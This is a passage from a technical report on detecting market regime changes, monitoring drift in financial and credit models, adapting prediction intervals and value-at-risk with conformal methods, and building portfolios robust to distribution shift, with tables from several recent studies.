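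The index can therefore detect a change like the one in March 2026, when stocks and bonds fell together, even if neither move is extreme. A filter that uses only stock returns would miss it.

A high score means only that the day was unusual, so an unusual rally can score as high as a crash. The index scores each day separately, so the user has to decide how many turbulent days make a crisis. The calculation requires a reliable covariance matrix, which is difficult to estimate for many assets, since 100 assets have 4,950 correlations. Once a crisis enters the history used to calculate μ and Σ, later crisis days score lower.

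### Why published charts look better than live signals

A filtered estimate uses data only up to the day it describes, while a smoothed estimate also uses later data. The smoothed estimate is more accurate, so historians should prefer it, but nobody could have acted on it at the time.

Live and smoothed estimates can differ greatly. In the filter example, a fall of 2% raised the live estimate of the chance of crisis to about 2%. If the market falls by 4% the next day, the smoothed estimate for the first day is 85%, because the second day was almost certainly part of a crisis and crises tend to last. A chart of smoothed estimates would therefore appear to show the model detecting the crisis on the first day, when its live estimate was 2%.

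Fitting the model to the whole sample adds more hindsight. A model fitted to data up to 2010 and then used to label 2007 has parameters that already reflect how volatile a crisis can get. Even a simple rule can have this problem. *Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion of Social Sentiment* (Haroon, 2026) labels an hour volatile if the previous day's volatility was above the median of the full dataset, which includes the test period. That one threshold probably adds little hindsight, but nobody could have calculated it at the time.

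Shu and colleagues recommend choosing a model's settings based on the regimes it would have identified in real time. Several earlier studies chose them by how well the model labelled regimes in hindsight, which favours settings that lose their accuracy in live use.

### Comparisons on real crises

*Geometric Observables for Financial Regime Detection* (Hammond, May 2026) compares three new detectors on nine crises. They use mathematics from quantum physics but run on ordinary computers. They represent each day's data on two funds, which track the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones, as a point in an abstract space. The first detector, the Berry phase rate, measures how fast the curvature of that space changes from day to day. The second, the Fisher determinant, measures how sharply the space separates similar market conditions. The third, multi-lag fidelity, measures how much today's point resembles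 those of recent days.

Hammond tuned each detector only on crises that had ended before the test year. Each score is the difference between a detector's average reading during the crisis and outside it, divided by the standard deviation.

| Crisis | Berry phase rate | Fisher determinant | Multi-lag fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | **0.77** | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Euro crisis, 2011 | 0.08 | 0.65 | **1.43** |
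| Chinese stock crash, 2015 | **1.18** | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Volatility shock, early 2018 | 1.10 | 1.44 | **1.99** |
| Sell-off, late 2018 | **0.61** | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Repo market stress, 2019 | 0.53 | 0.28 | **0.62** |
| Pandemic, 2020 | 0.34 | 0.63 | **0.88** |
| Interest-rate rises, 2022 | **0.72** | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| US bank failures, 2023 | **1.54** | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

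The Berry phase rate was the best detector in five of the nine crises and multi-lag fidelity in the other four, but each gave almost no signal in at least one crisis that the other detected clearly. Hammond concludes that they carry different information, which would be a reason to combine them. Nine crises are too few to show which detector suits which kind of crisis, and a formal test found no such pattern.

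The scores are also less impressive than they look. If the readings are normally distributed, a score of 0.72 means a random crisis day has a higher reading than a random ordinary day about 69% of the time. In a related version of the test, Hammond replaced the crises with random stretches of the same length and still got a median score of about 0.53. The Berry phase rate scored 0.71 in that version, just above what chance would plausibly produce. But the detector depends on a set of random matrices, and with four other sets its median score was 0.36 to 0.49.

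Another test measured the detection delay and the number of false alarms, which a user would care about more. It covered seven crises between 2015 and 2023, with each threshold set on earlier data to allow about two false alarms a year.

| Detector | Crises detected | Median delay in trading days | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest trained on past crises | 7 of 7 | 5 | 3.6 |
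| Rolling volatility | 6 of 7 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Multi-lag fidelity | 6 of 7 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Berry phase rate | 5 of 7 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Fisher determinant | 3 of 7 | 54 | 2.5 |
| Bayesian change-point detection | 0 of 7 | none | 0.0 |

The fastest detector had the most false alarms. The Berry phase rate had fewer but took almost five times as long to detect a crisis. Rolling volatility, which only compares recent volatility with past volatility, did as well as the best of the new detectors. Multi-lag fidelity detected as few as three crises in other runs of the same test.

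Change-point detection looks useless in this table because of the threshold used. When Hammond let the threshold adjust to the detector's own recent readings, the method found five of the seven crises, with a median delay of four days and 2.4 false alarms a year. Comparing detectors using only one kind of threshold can therefore lead researchers to reject a good one.

In a separate ranking of 46 methods on 17 crises, Hamilton's model came third, but no differences among the top 15 were statistically significant. A firm without a detector could reasonably start with rolling volatility or a hidden Markov model, and adopt a more complex method only if it detects regime changes sooner and raises fewer false alarms.

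### Adding text to prices

All these detectors respond only after prices move. Central banks often announce policy changes in words, which a language model can read. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on the US Treasury market from 2010 to 2024, using the minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings and 14 daily series such as bond yields and inflation.

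A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each meeting's minutes with the previous set and proposed a date whenever it identified a major policy change. A statistical test then checked whether the 14 series behaved differently before and after that date. Separately, a conventional detector proposed dates from the data, and the language model kept those that the minutes could plausibly explain. The final list combined both sets of dates.

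Yi and colleagues compared the results with 26 known policy changes. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of events found with the share of detections that were correct, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Events found | Correct detections | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector using data alone | 17 of 26 | 71% | 0.68 |
| Text, checked against the data | 20 of 26 | 87% | 0.82 |
| Best combination of text and data detector | 23 of 26 | 77% | 0.82 |

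Most of the improvement comes from the text. The data detector found three more events, including a change in March 2023 during the US bank failures, but adding it raised unmatched detections from three to seven.

This study measures how well the method dates changes in hindsight, not how quickly it would detect them as they happen. The statistical check uses 90 days of data after each proposed date. Most detections from text carry the date of a Fed meeting, although the Fed publishes the minutes three weeks later. The language model's training data also probably included later accounts of which meetings had been turning points.

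A detection counted as correct if it fell within 90 days of an event. Those windows cover more than 60% of the period, so dates picked at random would often have counted too. The 71% for the best data detector is therefore weak evidence that it works. The text detections are more convincing, because most matched the event to the day. But the events were nearly all actions or statements by the Fed, which its minutes are bound to describe. A crisis that starts elsewhere, like the forced sales of August 2007, may not appear in the minutes until later.

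### Drawdown and return after trading costs

Shu and colleagues tested whether regime signals are worth trading on. They used a crude rule, which was to hold a stock index in calm periods and short-term government bills in crises. They tested it on data from 1990 to 2023, assuming a cost of 0.1% per trade and a one-day delay between signal and trade. Each month they chose the jump penalty that had given the best Sharpe ratio over the previous eight years.

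| Index | Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (US) | Always invested | 10.2% | 0.48 | 55.2% |
| | Hidden Markov signal | 8.5% | 0.54 | 28.9% |
| | Jump-model signal | 11.2% | 0.68 | 26.6% |
| DAX (Germany) | Always invested | 6.8% | 0.30 | 72.7% |
| | Hidden Markov signal | 6.4% | 0.35 | 40.5% |
| | Jump-model signal | 8.6% | 0.44 | 39.4% |
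| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | Always invested | 0.8% | 0.12 | 79.1% |
| | Hidden Markov signal | 2.5% | 0.19 | 48.6% |
| | Jump-model signal | 4.7% | 0.31 | 45.3% |

The jump-model signal roughly halved the largest drawdown in the US and cut it by more than 40% in the other two markets. It also raised the annual return by 1 to 4 percentage points. Lower exposure alone can't explain these improvements. The strategy held US stocks 80% of the time, but a constant mix of 80% stocks and 20% bills would have had the same Sharpe ratio as the index and a drawdown of well over 40%.

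Trading costs explain little of the difference between the two signals. On the S&P 500, they come to about 0.3% a year for the hidden Markov model and 0.1% for the jump model, while the returns differ by 2.7 percentage points. Most of the gap must come from timing. The hidden Markov model signalled many short crises that were just noise, and it kept the portfolio out of the market during part of the late 1990s, when both volatility and returns were high.

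The reduction in drawdown is more trustworthy than the increase in return. Both signals reduced drawdown substantially in all three markets, but only the jump model raised the return in all three. Hammond got a similar result with a simple rule based on the Berry phase rate. Between 2005 and 2024, the rule cut the largest drawdown on US stocks from 55% to 27% but lowered the total return from 607% to 443%.

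The test also covers only a few long declines, several of which hit all three markets. Shu and colleagues knew about those declines when they chose the features, although they chose the penalty each month using only past data. The Japanese test started just as the country's asset bubble was bursting, which favours any strategy that is sometimes out of the market.

Many firms can't act on a signal within a day. When Shu and colleagues lengthened the delay to ten trading days, the jump model's Sharpe ratio stayed at about 0.70 on the S&P 500 but fell to 0.29 on the DAX, slightly below the index's own. A firm whose risk committee meets every two weeks should therefore test a signal with that delay.

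## Monitoring a model in use and correcting its error bars

A regime detector, such as a hidden Markov filter, can show that the market has changed, but not whether a particular model still works. A model may stay accurate through a volatile month, or fail in a quiet one because the relationship it learned no longer holds. A drift monitor can check the model's inputs and outputs immediately, but it can check the model's errors only once the outcomes are known. If the errors have grown, the firm can widen the model's error bars while it decides whether to retrain the model.

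### Why a market alarm isn't enough

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) studies a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks by expected return. Its 90-day forecasts failed in 2021, the year of the "meme stocks", when the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns averaged about −0.07, and in 2024, when it averaged about zero. Volatility did not signal either failure in advance.

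Sanderink then compared two alarms for days on which the model would do badly, one based only on the VIX and the other on the model's own recent rank correlations. Over the full test period, the VIX alarm had an AUC of 0.449, slightly worse than chance, while the rank-correlation alarm had an AUC of 0.721. The VIX alarm also sounded in 2019 and in both halves of 2023, when volatility was high but the model was profitable.

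These are simulations on one narrow group of stocks, and in the final 14 months the model missed the accuracy standard set for it in advance. A trading rule built around the better alarm had a Sharpe ratio of 1.88, compared with 2.73 for the model left running, and it cut the largest drawdown in crises only from 7.4% to 6.7%. The study is good evidence that market volatility doesn't measure a model's health, but not that acting on a better measure improves returns.

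### What a firm can track, and how soon

| | Model that forecasts tomorrow's return | Model that predicts default within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | At once |
| Outputs | At once | At once |
| Early signs of error | During the day | First missed payments, after a month or two |
| Complete errors | Next day | After a year |

A common definition of default, given in *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025), is falling 90 days behind on payments within 12 months of receiving the loan. Under this definition, every loan in the training data must be at least a year old. A model launched in March 2020 would have learned from loans made no later than March 2019, and the full results of the first loans it approved would have arrived in March 2021.

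Partial outcomes can show that a model is failing before the forecast period ends. Sanderink checked the stock rankings against returns from only part of that period. When the relation the model had learned broke down, this check raised an alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of completed forecasts. A lender can similarly count first missed payments, although the payment holidays of 2020 hid many of them.

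### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The usual input check in credit scoring is the population stability index. An analyst divides an input, or the model's score, into bands and calculates the share of cases in each band, once for the training data (p) and once for recent data (q). Then

index = sum over all bands of (q − p) × ln(q / p).

In this example, a lender's applicants have become riskier:

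| Credit score | Training share (p) | Recent share (q) | (q − p) × ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 600–659 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 660–719 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 720 and above | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.128 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one, so the 0.128 here is a small change.

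The rule ignores sample size, although small samples vary more by chance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who recommend cut-offs that depend on the number of cases and bands. With four bands and a very large training set, the index has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding roughly 7.8 divided by the number of recent applicants, even if nothing has changed. That cut-off is 0.156 for 50 applicants, so an index of 0.128 could easily be noise. For 1,000 applicants it is 0.008, so the same index would almost certainly reflect a real change, though not necessarily a harmful one.

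A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this without bands. For every value x, it compares the share of training cases at or below x with the share of recent cases at or below x. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. With n training cases and m recent ones, the gap is significant at the 5% level if

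D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m).

In the example, 30% of the training applicants but 45% of the recent ones scored below 660, so D is at least 0.15. With 10,000 training applicants and 500 recent ones, the cut-off is 0.062, so the test raises an alarm. With only 50 recent applicants, the cut-off is 0.19, so a D of 0.15 would not raise an alarm.

With a million cases in each sample, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, so a large lender should also look at the size of D. In *Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies using Synthetic Data and Outliers*, Varshavskiy, Boboeva and colleagues (2025) averaged D over the numerical inputs of each of several credit datasets, using a similar measure for categorical inputs. The average was 0.005 for Uzbekistan, 0.18 for Azerbaijan, with data from before and after an armed conflict, and 0.225 for Tajikistan, with data from before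 and after a trade conflict.

Both checks produce false alarms if a firm runs enough of them. A lender that tests 50 inputs every month at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a month. At the 0.1% level it should expect one every 20 months, but it will miss smaller changes. The cut-offs also assume independent cases, but volatile days in market data come in clusters, so two ordinary months can look significantly different.

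### Why input checks miss concept shift

Suppose the lender's model predicts default rates of 12%, 6%, 2% and 1% for the four score bands, from lowest to highest. The average predicted rate is 3.5% for the training mix of applicants and 4.8% for the recent mix. If the default rate within each band hasn't changed, the model's predictions are still right, even though the stability index has risen to 0.128.

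Now suppose the mix stays the same but the default rate doubles in every band. The model still predicts 3.5%, but the actual rate is 7%, and the index is zero. In the subprime boom, when average credit scores were rising, an input check would even have made borrowers look as if they were becoming safer.

Tracking the model's outputs can't reveal a change that leaves the distribution of its inputs the same, because the outputs are calculated from the inputs. This includes the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, so any alarm based on these numbers must sound equally often before and after the change. Sanderink proves a version of this result and demonstrates it with an image classifier. The classifier's estimated uncertainty, averaged over 10,000 pictures, detected blurred or otherwise corrupted images with an AUC of 0.955. When only the correct labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.5,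 no better than chance. For the stock-ranking model, the same kind of average had an AUC of about 0.55.

The proof covers only pure concept shift, where the relation between inputs and outcome changes but the distribution of the inputs does not. In a real crisis the inputs usually change too, so a check on them may well raise an alarm, and it can do so a year before a lender has any outcomes. But the lender can't tell from the alarm whether the relation between inputs and outcome has also changed.

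The size of a shift in the data is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. In *Predict the Future from the Past?*, Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) trained language models to classify 418,893 social media posts about stocks, from 2014 to 2016, as positive or negative. The rank correlation between the change in the data from one month to the next and the loss of accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.39, depending on the model, even though their measure of change used the correct labels, which an input check doesn't have.

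### ADWIN and the wait for enough errors

Once outcomes are known, a firm can track a model's errors directly. One widely used method is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It works on any series of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one.

1. Add the latest number to a window of recent ones.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point in turn.
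3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, raise an alarm and drop the oldest numbers. Repeat until no split exceeds the limit.

For an older part of length a and a newer part of length b, the limit is

ε = √( ln(4 × (a + b) / δ) / (2m) ), where m = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

and δ is the false-alarm probability that the user accepts. The window grows while nothing changes, which makes its average more precise. After an alarm it shrinks to the newer data, so its average reflects current conditions.

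The model from the error-gap example is wrong 10% of the time in calm periods and 40% in a crisis. If the window holds 1,000 calm predictions, δ is 5%, and the observed error rates match the true ones, ADWIN needs 68 crisis predictions before the 30-point gap exceeds the limit. A model that makes one prediction each trading day would take more than three months to make that many. In early 2020, the S&P 500 fell from peak to trough in 33 calendar days. A large lender could collect 68 outcomes in a day, but they would be for loans made a year earlier.

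### Fifteen detectors on a bank's transactions

Most tests of drift detectors assume that outcomes are known immediately and that a retrained model can replace the old one without delay. At BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, the correct label for a transaction typically takes 10 days to arrive, and checking a new model before launch takes another four weeks. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* (Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues) measured the effect of these delays using 1,093,587 of the bank's transactions from a period of 5.6 years.

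The model was a random forest that classified each transaction as accepted or refused. The team built it with the bank's guidance, though it wasn't the bank's live model, and trained it on the first 400,000 transactions. They then ran it on the remaining transactions in order, using 15 versions of drift detectors to decide when to retrain. Some detectors compared inputs, others (including ADWIN) tracked errors, and two used the model's uncertainty. After an alarm, the team trained a new model on recent data, but the old one kept making predictions until the delays had passed. They also tested retraining at fixed intervals.

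The team measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. The best strategy scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. The team estimated that a difference of 0.01 affects about 3,000 transactions, so this gap of 0.0038 affects roughly 1,100.

The abstract states that ignoring delays overstates the detectors' benefit by up to 39.86%, but the paper doesn't show how this figure was calculated. It would fit the gain from retraining. If a model that was never retrained scored just under 0.578, retraining would add about 0.0133 without delays and 0.0095 with them, and the first gain is 40% larger. The figure can't refer to total accuracy, since the two best scores differ by less than 1%.

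The delays also changed which detector scored highest, from Page-Hinkley to HDDM-W, both of which are error-based. HDDM-W did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. At the original four-week delay, 40 detector settings offered the best trade-off between accuracy and number of retrainings. Without retuning, only 9 of them still did at a two-week delay, but 32 did at an eight-week delay. On a separate set of electricity prices, where conditions change faster, no strategy did better than keeping the original model when the bank's delays applied.

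The bank's data contain mostly gradual changes, so the study doesn't show how these detectors perform in a crisis. A firm should repeat the method with its own delays before it chooses a detector.

### Looking for regimes inside a model

If a neural network's internal activity differed between calm and crisis, a monitor might use it to detect a change of regime without waiting for outcomes. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, looked for such a signal in Mamba, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step. They trained it on about 21 years of daily data for 50 large US companies, along with economic indicators, to predict returns over the next five days. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break Mamba's internal activity down into simpler features.

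In an earlier version of the study, these features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. Roy and colleagues later traced this result to two flaws. They had defined the regimes using variables that were also inputs to the network, and they had trained the network to name the regime as a side task. After they removed both flaws, the score fell to 0.398, compared with 0.435 for a logistic regression on the raw inputs and 0.364 for features from an untrained network.

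The features were no better at detecting when the regime changed. The detector's signals of a change were right 2.2% of the time, compared with 2.1% for randomly shifted dates. A few features closely followed a published index of financial stress, with correlations of up to 0.79, but Roy and colleagues think these features may simply reflect the volatility figures the network received as inputs.

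The study tested only one network, which had almost no ability to predict returns, so a model that had learned something useful about markets might represent regimes more clearly. The study is most useful as a warning to anyone who tests an internal monitor. The earlier version passed tests on data from the 2008 crisis and the pandemic because the same flaws were present in those periods.

### Prediction intervals from past errors

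A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Its coverage is the share of outcomes that do fall inside. Conformal prediction builds such intervals around any model's forecasts from the errors it has made on data it wasn't trained on. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict 99 other outcomes, and record the size of each error.
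3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest.
4. Add this number to the next forecast and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

If the next error comes from the same distribution as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99. This holds for any model and any shape of distribution. The method requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning any order is equally likely. A crisis breaks this condition because the large errors all come at the end.

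Suppose the errors of a daily return forecast are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1% in calm periods and 3% in a crisis. The 90% interval from calm data is the forecast ±1.64%. When the crisis starts, only 42% of outcomes fall inside it. Updating the stored errors every day widens the interval, but slowly. If the firm keeps the last 500 errors, the interval after 20 crisis days is only about ±1.75% and covers 44% of outcomes.

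### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use each hit or miss to adjust the next interval. Their method keeps a setting for the miss rate, which starts at the target. A setting of 0.10 makes the interval reach the 90th percentile of past errors, and a lower setting makes it wider. After each outcome,

next setting = current setting + step size × (target rate − 1 if the outcome missed the interval, or − 0 if it did not).

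With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.02, every miss lowers the setting by 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, and every hit raises it by 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The table shows a run of misses, using the calm errors from the example above.

| Misses in a row | Setting | Interval around the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | ±1.64% |
| 1 | 0.082 | ±1.74% |
| 2 | 0.064 | ±1.85% |
| 3 | 0.046 | ±2.00% |
| 4 | 0.028 | ±2.20% |
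| 5 | 0.010 | ±2.58% |
| 6 | −0.008 | Unbounded |

In the crisis, a 90% interval would need to be about ±4.9%. The method never produces that width here, because calm data contain almost no errors that large. After five misses the interval is still about half as wide as needed, and after the sixth it includes every possible return. An unbounded interval can't miss, so the setting rises by 0.002 a day and stays negative for four days.

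Even in this crisis, the probability of six misses in a row is less than 2%. More often, hits and misses alternate, and the setting takes roughly 13 trading days to fall to zero. A larger step size would make it fall faster, but the intervals would vary more in calm periods.

The method does have a guarantee that holds for any data, including a crisis unlike all earlier ones. After T predictions, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

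(the larger of the starting setting and 1 minus it, plus the step size) / (T × step size).

In the example, this limit is 0.92 / (0.02 × T), or 46 / T. After 20 days it is 2.3, which is no constraint because a miss rate can't exceed 1. After 250 days, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%. It is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after 4,600 days, or about 18 years.

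The guarantee holds only on average over the long run, so it does not cover the first days of a crisis specifically. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee for this reason. A useless method could meet it at 90% coverage by giving an unbounded interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90% and a step size of 0.005. The forecasts came from GARCH, a standard formula that predicts volatility from recent returns and volatility. For Fannie Mae in 2008, coverage with a fixed setting fell far below the target, while the adaptive method stayed close to it. But they averaged coverage over two years, so their charts can't show how many outcomes the intervals missed in the first weeks of the crisis.

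The method suits trading better than lending because it adjusts the intervals only after outcomes are known. If defaults take a year to confirm, the intervals start to widen a year after the first bad loans.

### Recent tests on value-at-risk

Value-at-risk is a one-sided interval, since only losses above it count as misses. At the 99% level, losses should exceed it on 1% of days. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) tested several conformal corrections on a US stock index and 16 stock portfolios from January 2018 to December 2024, a period that includes the pandemic crash and the interest-rate rises of 2022.

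Schmitt used adaptive conformal inference to correct value-at-risk forecasts from historical simulation, GARCH and a machine learning model made of boosted decision trees. Historical simulation adapts slowly because it takes value-at-risk directly from the returns of the past 500 days. Without correction, losses on the index exceeded value-at-risk on 1.83% of days for historical simulation, 1.94% for GARCH and 4.05% for the trees. The correction reduced these rates to 1.48%, 1.14% and 1.14%.

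Schmitt's own method doesn't wait for misses. Each day, it adds a buffer calculated from past forecast errors, and gives each error the weight

e^(−λ × age in days) × e^(−distance² / 2h²).

The first factor gives more weight to recent errors. The distance in the second factor measures how much that day's market conditions, such as volatility, differed from today's. The numbers λ and h control how quickly the weights fall. When volatility jumps, errors from earlier volatile periods gain weight at once. A simpler version uses only the first factor.

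The table shows how often losses exceeded value-at-risk on the most volatile fifth of days, averaged over the 16 portfolios.

| Correction | Historical simulation | GARCH | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55% | 0.89% | 4.93% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.64% | 0.54% | 1.12% |
| Weighted by age | 1.21% | 0.59% | 1.04% |
| Weighted by age and market conditions | 0.82% | 0.45% | 1.30% |

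Every correction helped the worst original forecasts most. GARCH already reacts to volatility, so it was safe on these days without correction, and its excess losses came mostly in calmer markets. Matching market conditions helped historical simulation but not the boosted trees. It also raised the average value-at-risk for historical simulation to 6.3% of the portfolio, compared with 5.2% for adaptive conformal inference and 3.9% without correction. With a higher value-at-risk, an investor must hold more capital or take smaller positions.

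The differences between the corrections come from very few days. The most volatile fifth of the test period has about 350 days. With historical simulation, losses on the index exceeded value-at-risk on eight of those days (2.29%) under adaptive conformal inference and on three (0.86%) under Schmitt's full method. The 16 portfolios show the same pattern, but they cover the same days, so they add little independent evidence.

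No correction stopped the excess losses from clustering when the forecast came from historical simulation. At most one of the 16 portfolios passed a statistical test for clustering, compared with 13 or 14 when Schmitt applied the weighted methods or adaptive conformal inference to GARCH forecasts. A firm whose value-at-risk model reacts slowly should therefore replace that model before correcting its intervals.

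*Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) lists similar work by Fantazzini (2024) on crypto-assets and by Aich and colleagues (2025) on risk forecasts that adapt over time.

Better intervals don't necessarily lead to better trades. Sanderink tested eight preplanned ways of using the width of conformal intervals to adjust stock positions, and none clearly helped. The best raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to +0.23.

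## Training for conditions worse than the past

Adaptive intervals widen only after a model's predictions have started to go wrong. A builder can also prepare a model before launch by choosing it for how well it performs in conditions worse than those on record. This is called robust training, and its main method is distributionally robust optimisation.

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on past data, where "loss" means a penalty for errors, such as the squared forecast error. Robust training looks for the model θ that minimises

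the maximum of E_P[loss(θ)] over all distributions P with D(P, P₀) ≤ δ.

Here P₀ is the historical distribution, D measures the distance between two distributions, and E_P is the average under P. In effect, the builder picks a model, and an adversary then picks the distribution within δ of P₀ on which it performs worst. When δ is zero, this is ordinary training.

Suppose the adversary can change only the crisis share. The original and refitted models from the error-gap example have the same error at a share of about 23%, so the original has the lower worst-case error if the adversary's limit is below that, and the refitted model does if it is above. The builder no longer has to forecast the crisis share but still has to estimate how high it could go, which is not much easier.

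### Distance as the cost of moving probability

In that example, the adversary could only reweight the days already on record. Under the Wasserstein distance, it can also add days with new returns. A record of 100 past daily returns can be treated as 100 piles of probability, each weighing 1%. The adversary can move any pile to a different return, and each move counts as the pile's weight times the square of the distance moved. The discrepancy between two distributions is the smallest total needed to turn one into the other.

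With a budget δ of 1, measured in squared percentage points, the adversary could lower all 100 returns by 1 point, since 100 × 1% × 1² = 1. It could also lower only one day's return by 10 points, since 1% × 10² = 1. The second option creates a crash but cuts the average return by only 0.1 points, compared with 1 point for the first. The adversary's choice depends on which loss the builder is trying to limit. The square root of δ, called the radius, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the returns.

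### A portfolio that distrusts its data

Blanchet, Chen and Zhou (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Wasserstein Distances*, applied this idea to the classic problem of finding the portfolio with the lowest variance for a required average return. Each observation is now a list of returns, one per asset, and the simplest choice is to measure a move by the straight-line distance between the old list and the new one. The adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but the worst case has a short formula:

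worst-case volatility = historical volatility + radius × √(sum of squared weights).

The worst-case average return is the historical average minus the same penalty, so the search over distributions reduces to a penalty on large weights. The penalty equals the full radius for a portfolio with everything in one asset, and half the radius for one split equally between four assets.

If the adversary moves a list of returns by some distance, the portfolio's return changes by at most that distance times the square root of the sum of squared weights. To raise volatility as much as possible, the adversary moves each day's portfolio return further from the average, in proportion to how far away it already was. The worst case for volatility is therefore the historical record with larger swings, rather than a new kind of crisis.

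This example uses two uncorrelated assets with volatilities of 10% and 30%, and ignores the required return. The weights that minimise variance are proportional to 1/0.10² and 1/0.30², which gives 90% and 10%. The table shows the weights that minimise worst-case volatility as the radius grows. The last two columns show results for the same weights in a crisis where the correlation rises to 0.8 and in another where the calmer asset's volatility jumps from 10% to 40%.

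| Radius | Weights (calmer / riskier asset) | Volatility if history repeats | Volatility if correlation rises | Volatility if the calmer asset turns risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% / 10% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 36.1% |
| 10% | 82% / 18% | 9.8% | 12.8% | 33.4% |
| 20% | 76% / 24% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 31.3% |
| 50% | 65% / 35% | 12.4% | 16.2% | 28.0% |
| No limit | 50% / 50% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 25.0% |

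The less the data are trusted, the closer the portfolio moves to equal shares. This helps if the calmer asset turns out to be riskier than its record suggests, but hurts if correlations rise. When the correlation is above one third, the best portfolio without short selling holds only the calmer asset, so shifting towards equal shares moves the portfolio away from the best one.

The adversary can choose distributions in which both assets fall together. But a one-point move in either asset counts equally against the adversary's limit, so it does the most damage by moving the asset that holds most of the money. Blanchet and colleagues mention other ways to count moves against the limit, including one based on industry groups. A model builder worried about rising correlations could make joint moves in related assets count less.

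The wrong choice of distance can remove the protection. If the distance measures a move by the largest change in any one asset, the penalty is the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is always 1 for a portfolio without short positions, so every such portfolio gets the same penalty, as *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) points out.

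### How much distrust to build in

Robust training does almost nothing if the radius is too small, but if it is too large, the data hardly matter and the portfolio approaches an equal split among the assets. Blanchet and colleagues use the data to set the radius. Each distribution within the radius has its own best portfolio, and they choose the smallest radius for which these portfolios include the truly best one with, say, 95% confidence. The resulting radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.

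This rule protects against sampling error but not against a crisis, because it assumes that returns are stationary (their statistical properties don't change over time). In the earlier filter example, daily volatility was 1% in calm periods and 3% in a crisis. The Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with the same mean is the difference in their volatilities, so the radius would have to be 2 percentage points to reach the crisis distribution. The sampling error in the average of 1,000 calm returns is only about 0.03 points. The rule sets the radius to some multiple of an error like this, so the radius shrinks as calm data accumulate, even though the distance to a crisis stays the same.

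A firm that wants protection against a crisis therefore has to set a larger radius by judgement, perhaps from the distance between past calm and crisis data, and accept lower returns in ordinary years. For example, a portfolio with 80% in an asset that earns 8% and 20% in one that earns 4% returns 7.2%. A very large radius leads to equal shares, which return 6%, so the firm gives up 1.2 percentage points in every year in which the estimates were right.

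In most back-tests, portfolios built with some distrust of past data did better than those built with none. The published version of the paper, Blanchet, Chen and Zhou (2021), compares the robust portfolio with several standard methods on S&P 500 stocks from 2000 to 2017. The robust portfolio's average returns were no worse than any other method's, and they varied much less. The period includes 2008, but an average over 18 years doesn't show how the portfolio did in that crisis. *On Cost-Sensitive Distributionally Robust Log-Optimal Portfolio* (2024) tried radii from 0 to 1 in a trading test, and by the end of 2023 the portfolio with a radius of zero, meaning no distrust, had done worst. In simulations, *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) found that small to moderate radii gave the best performance on new data, while larger radii gave the most reliable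 performance.

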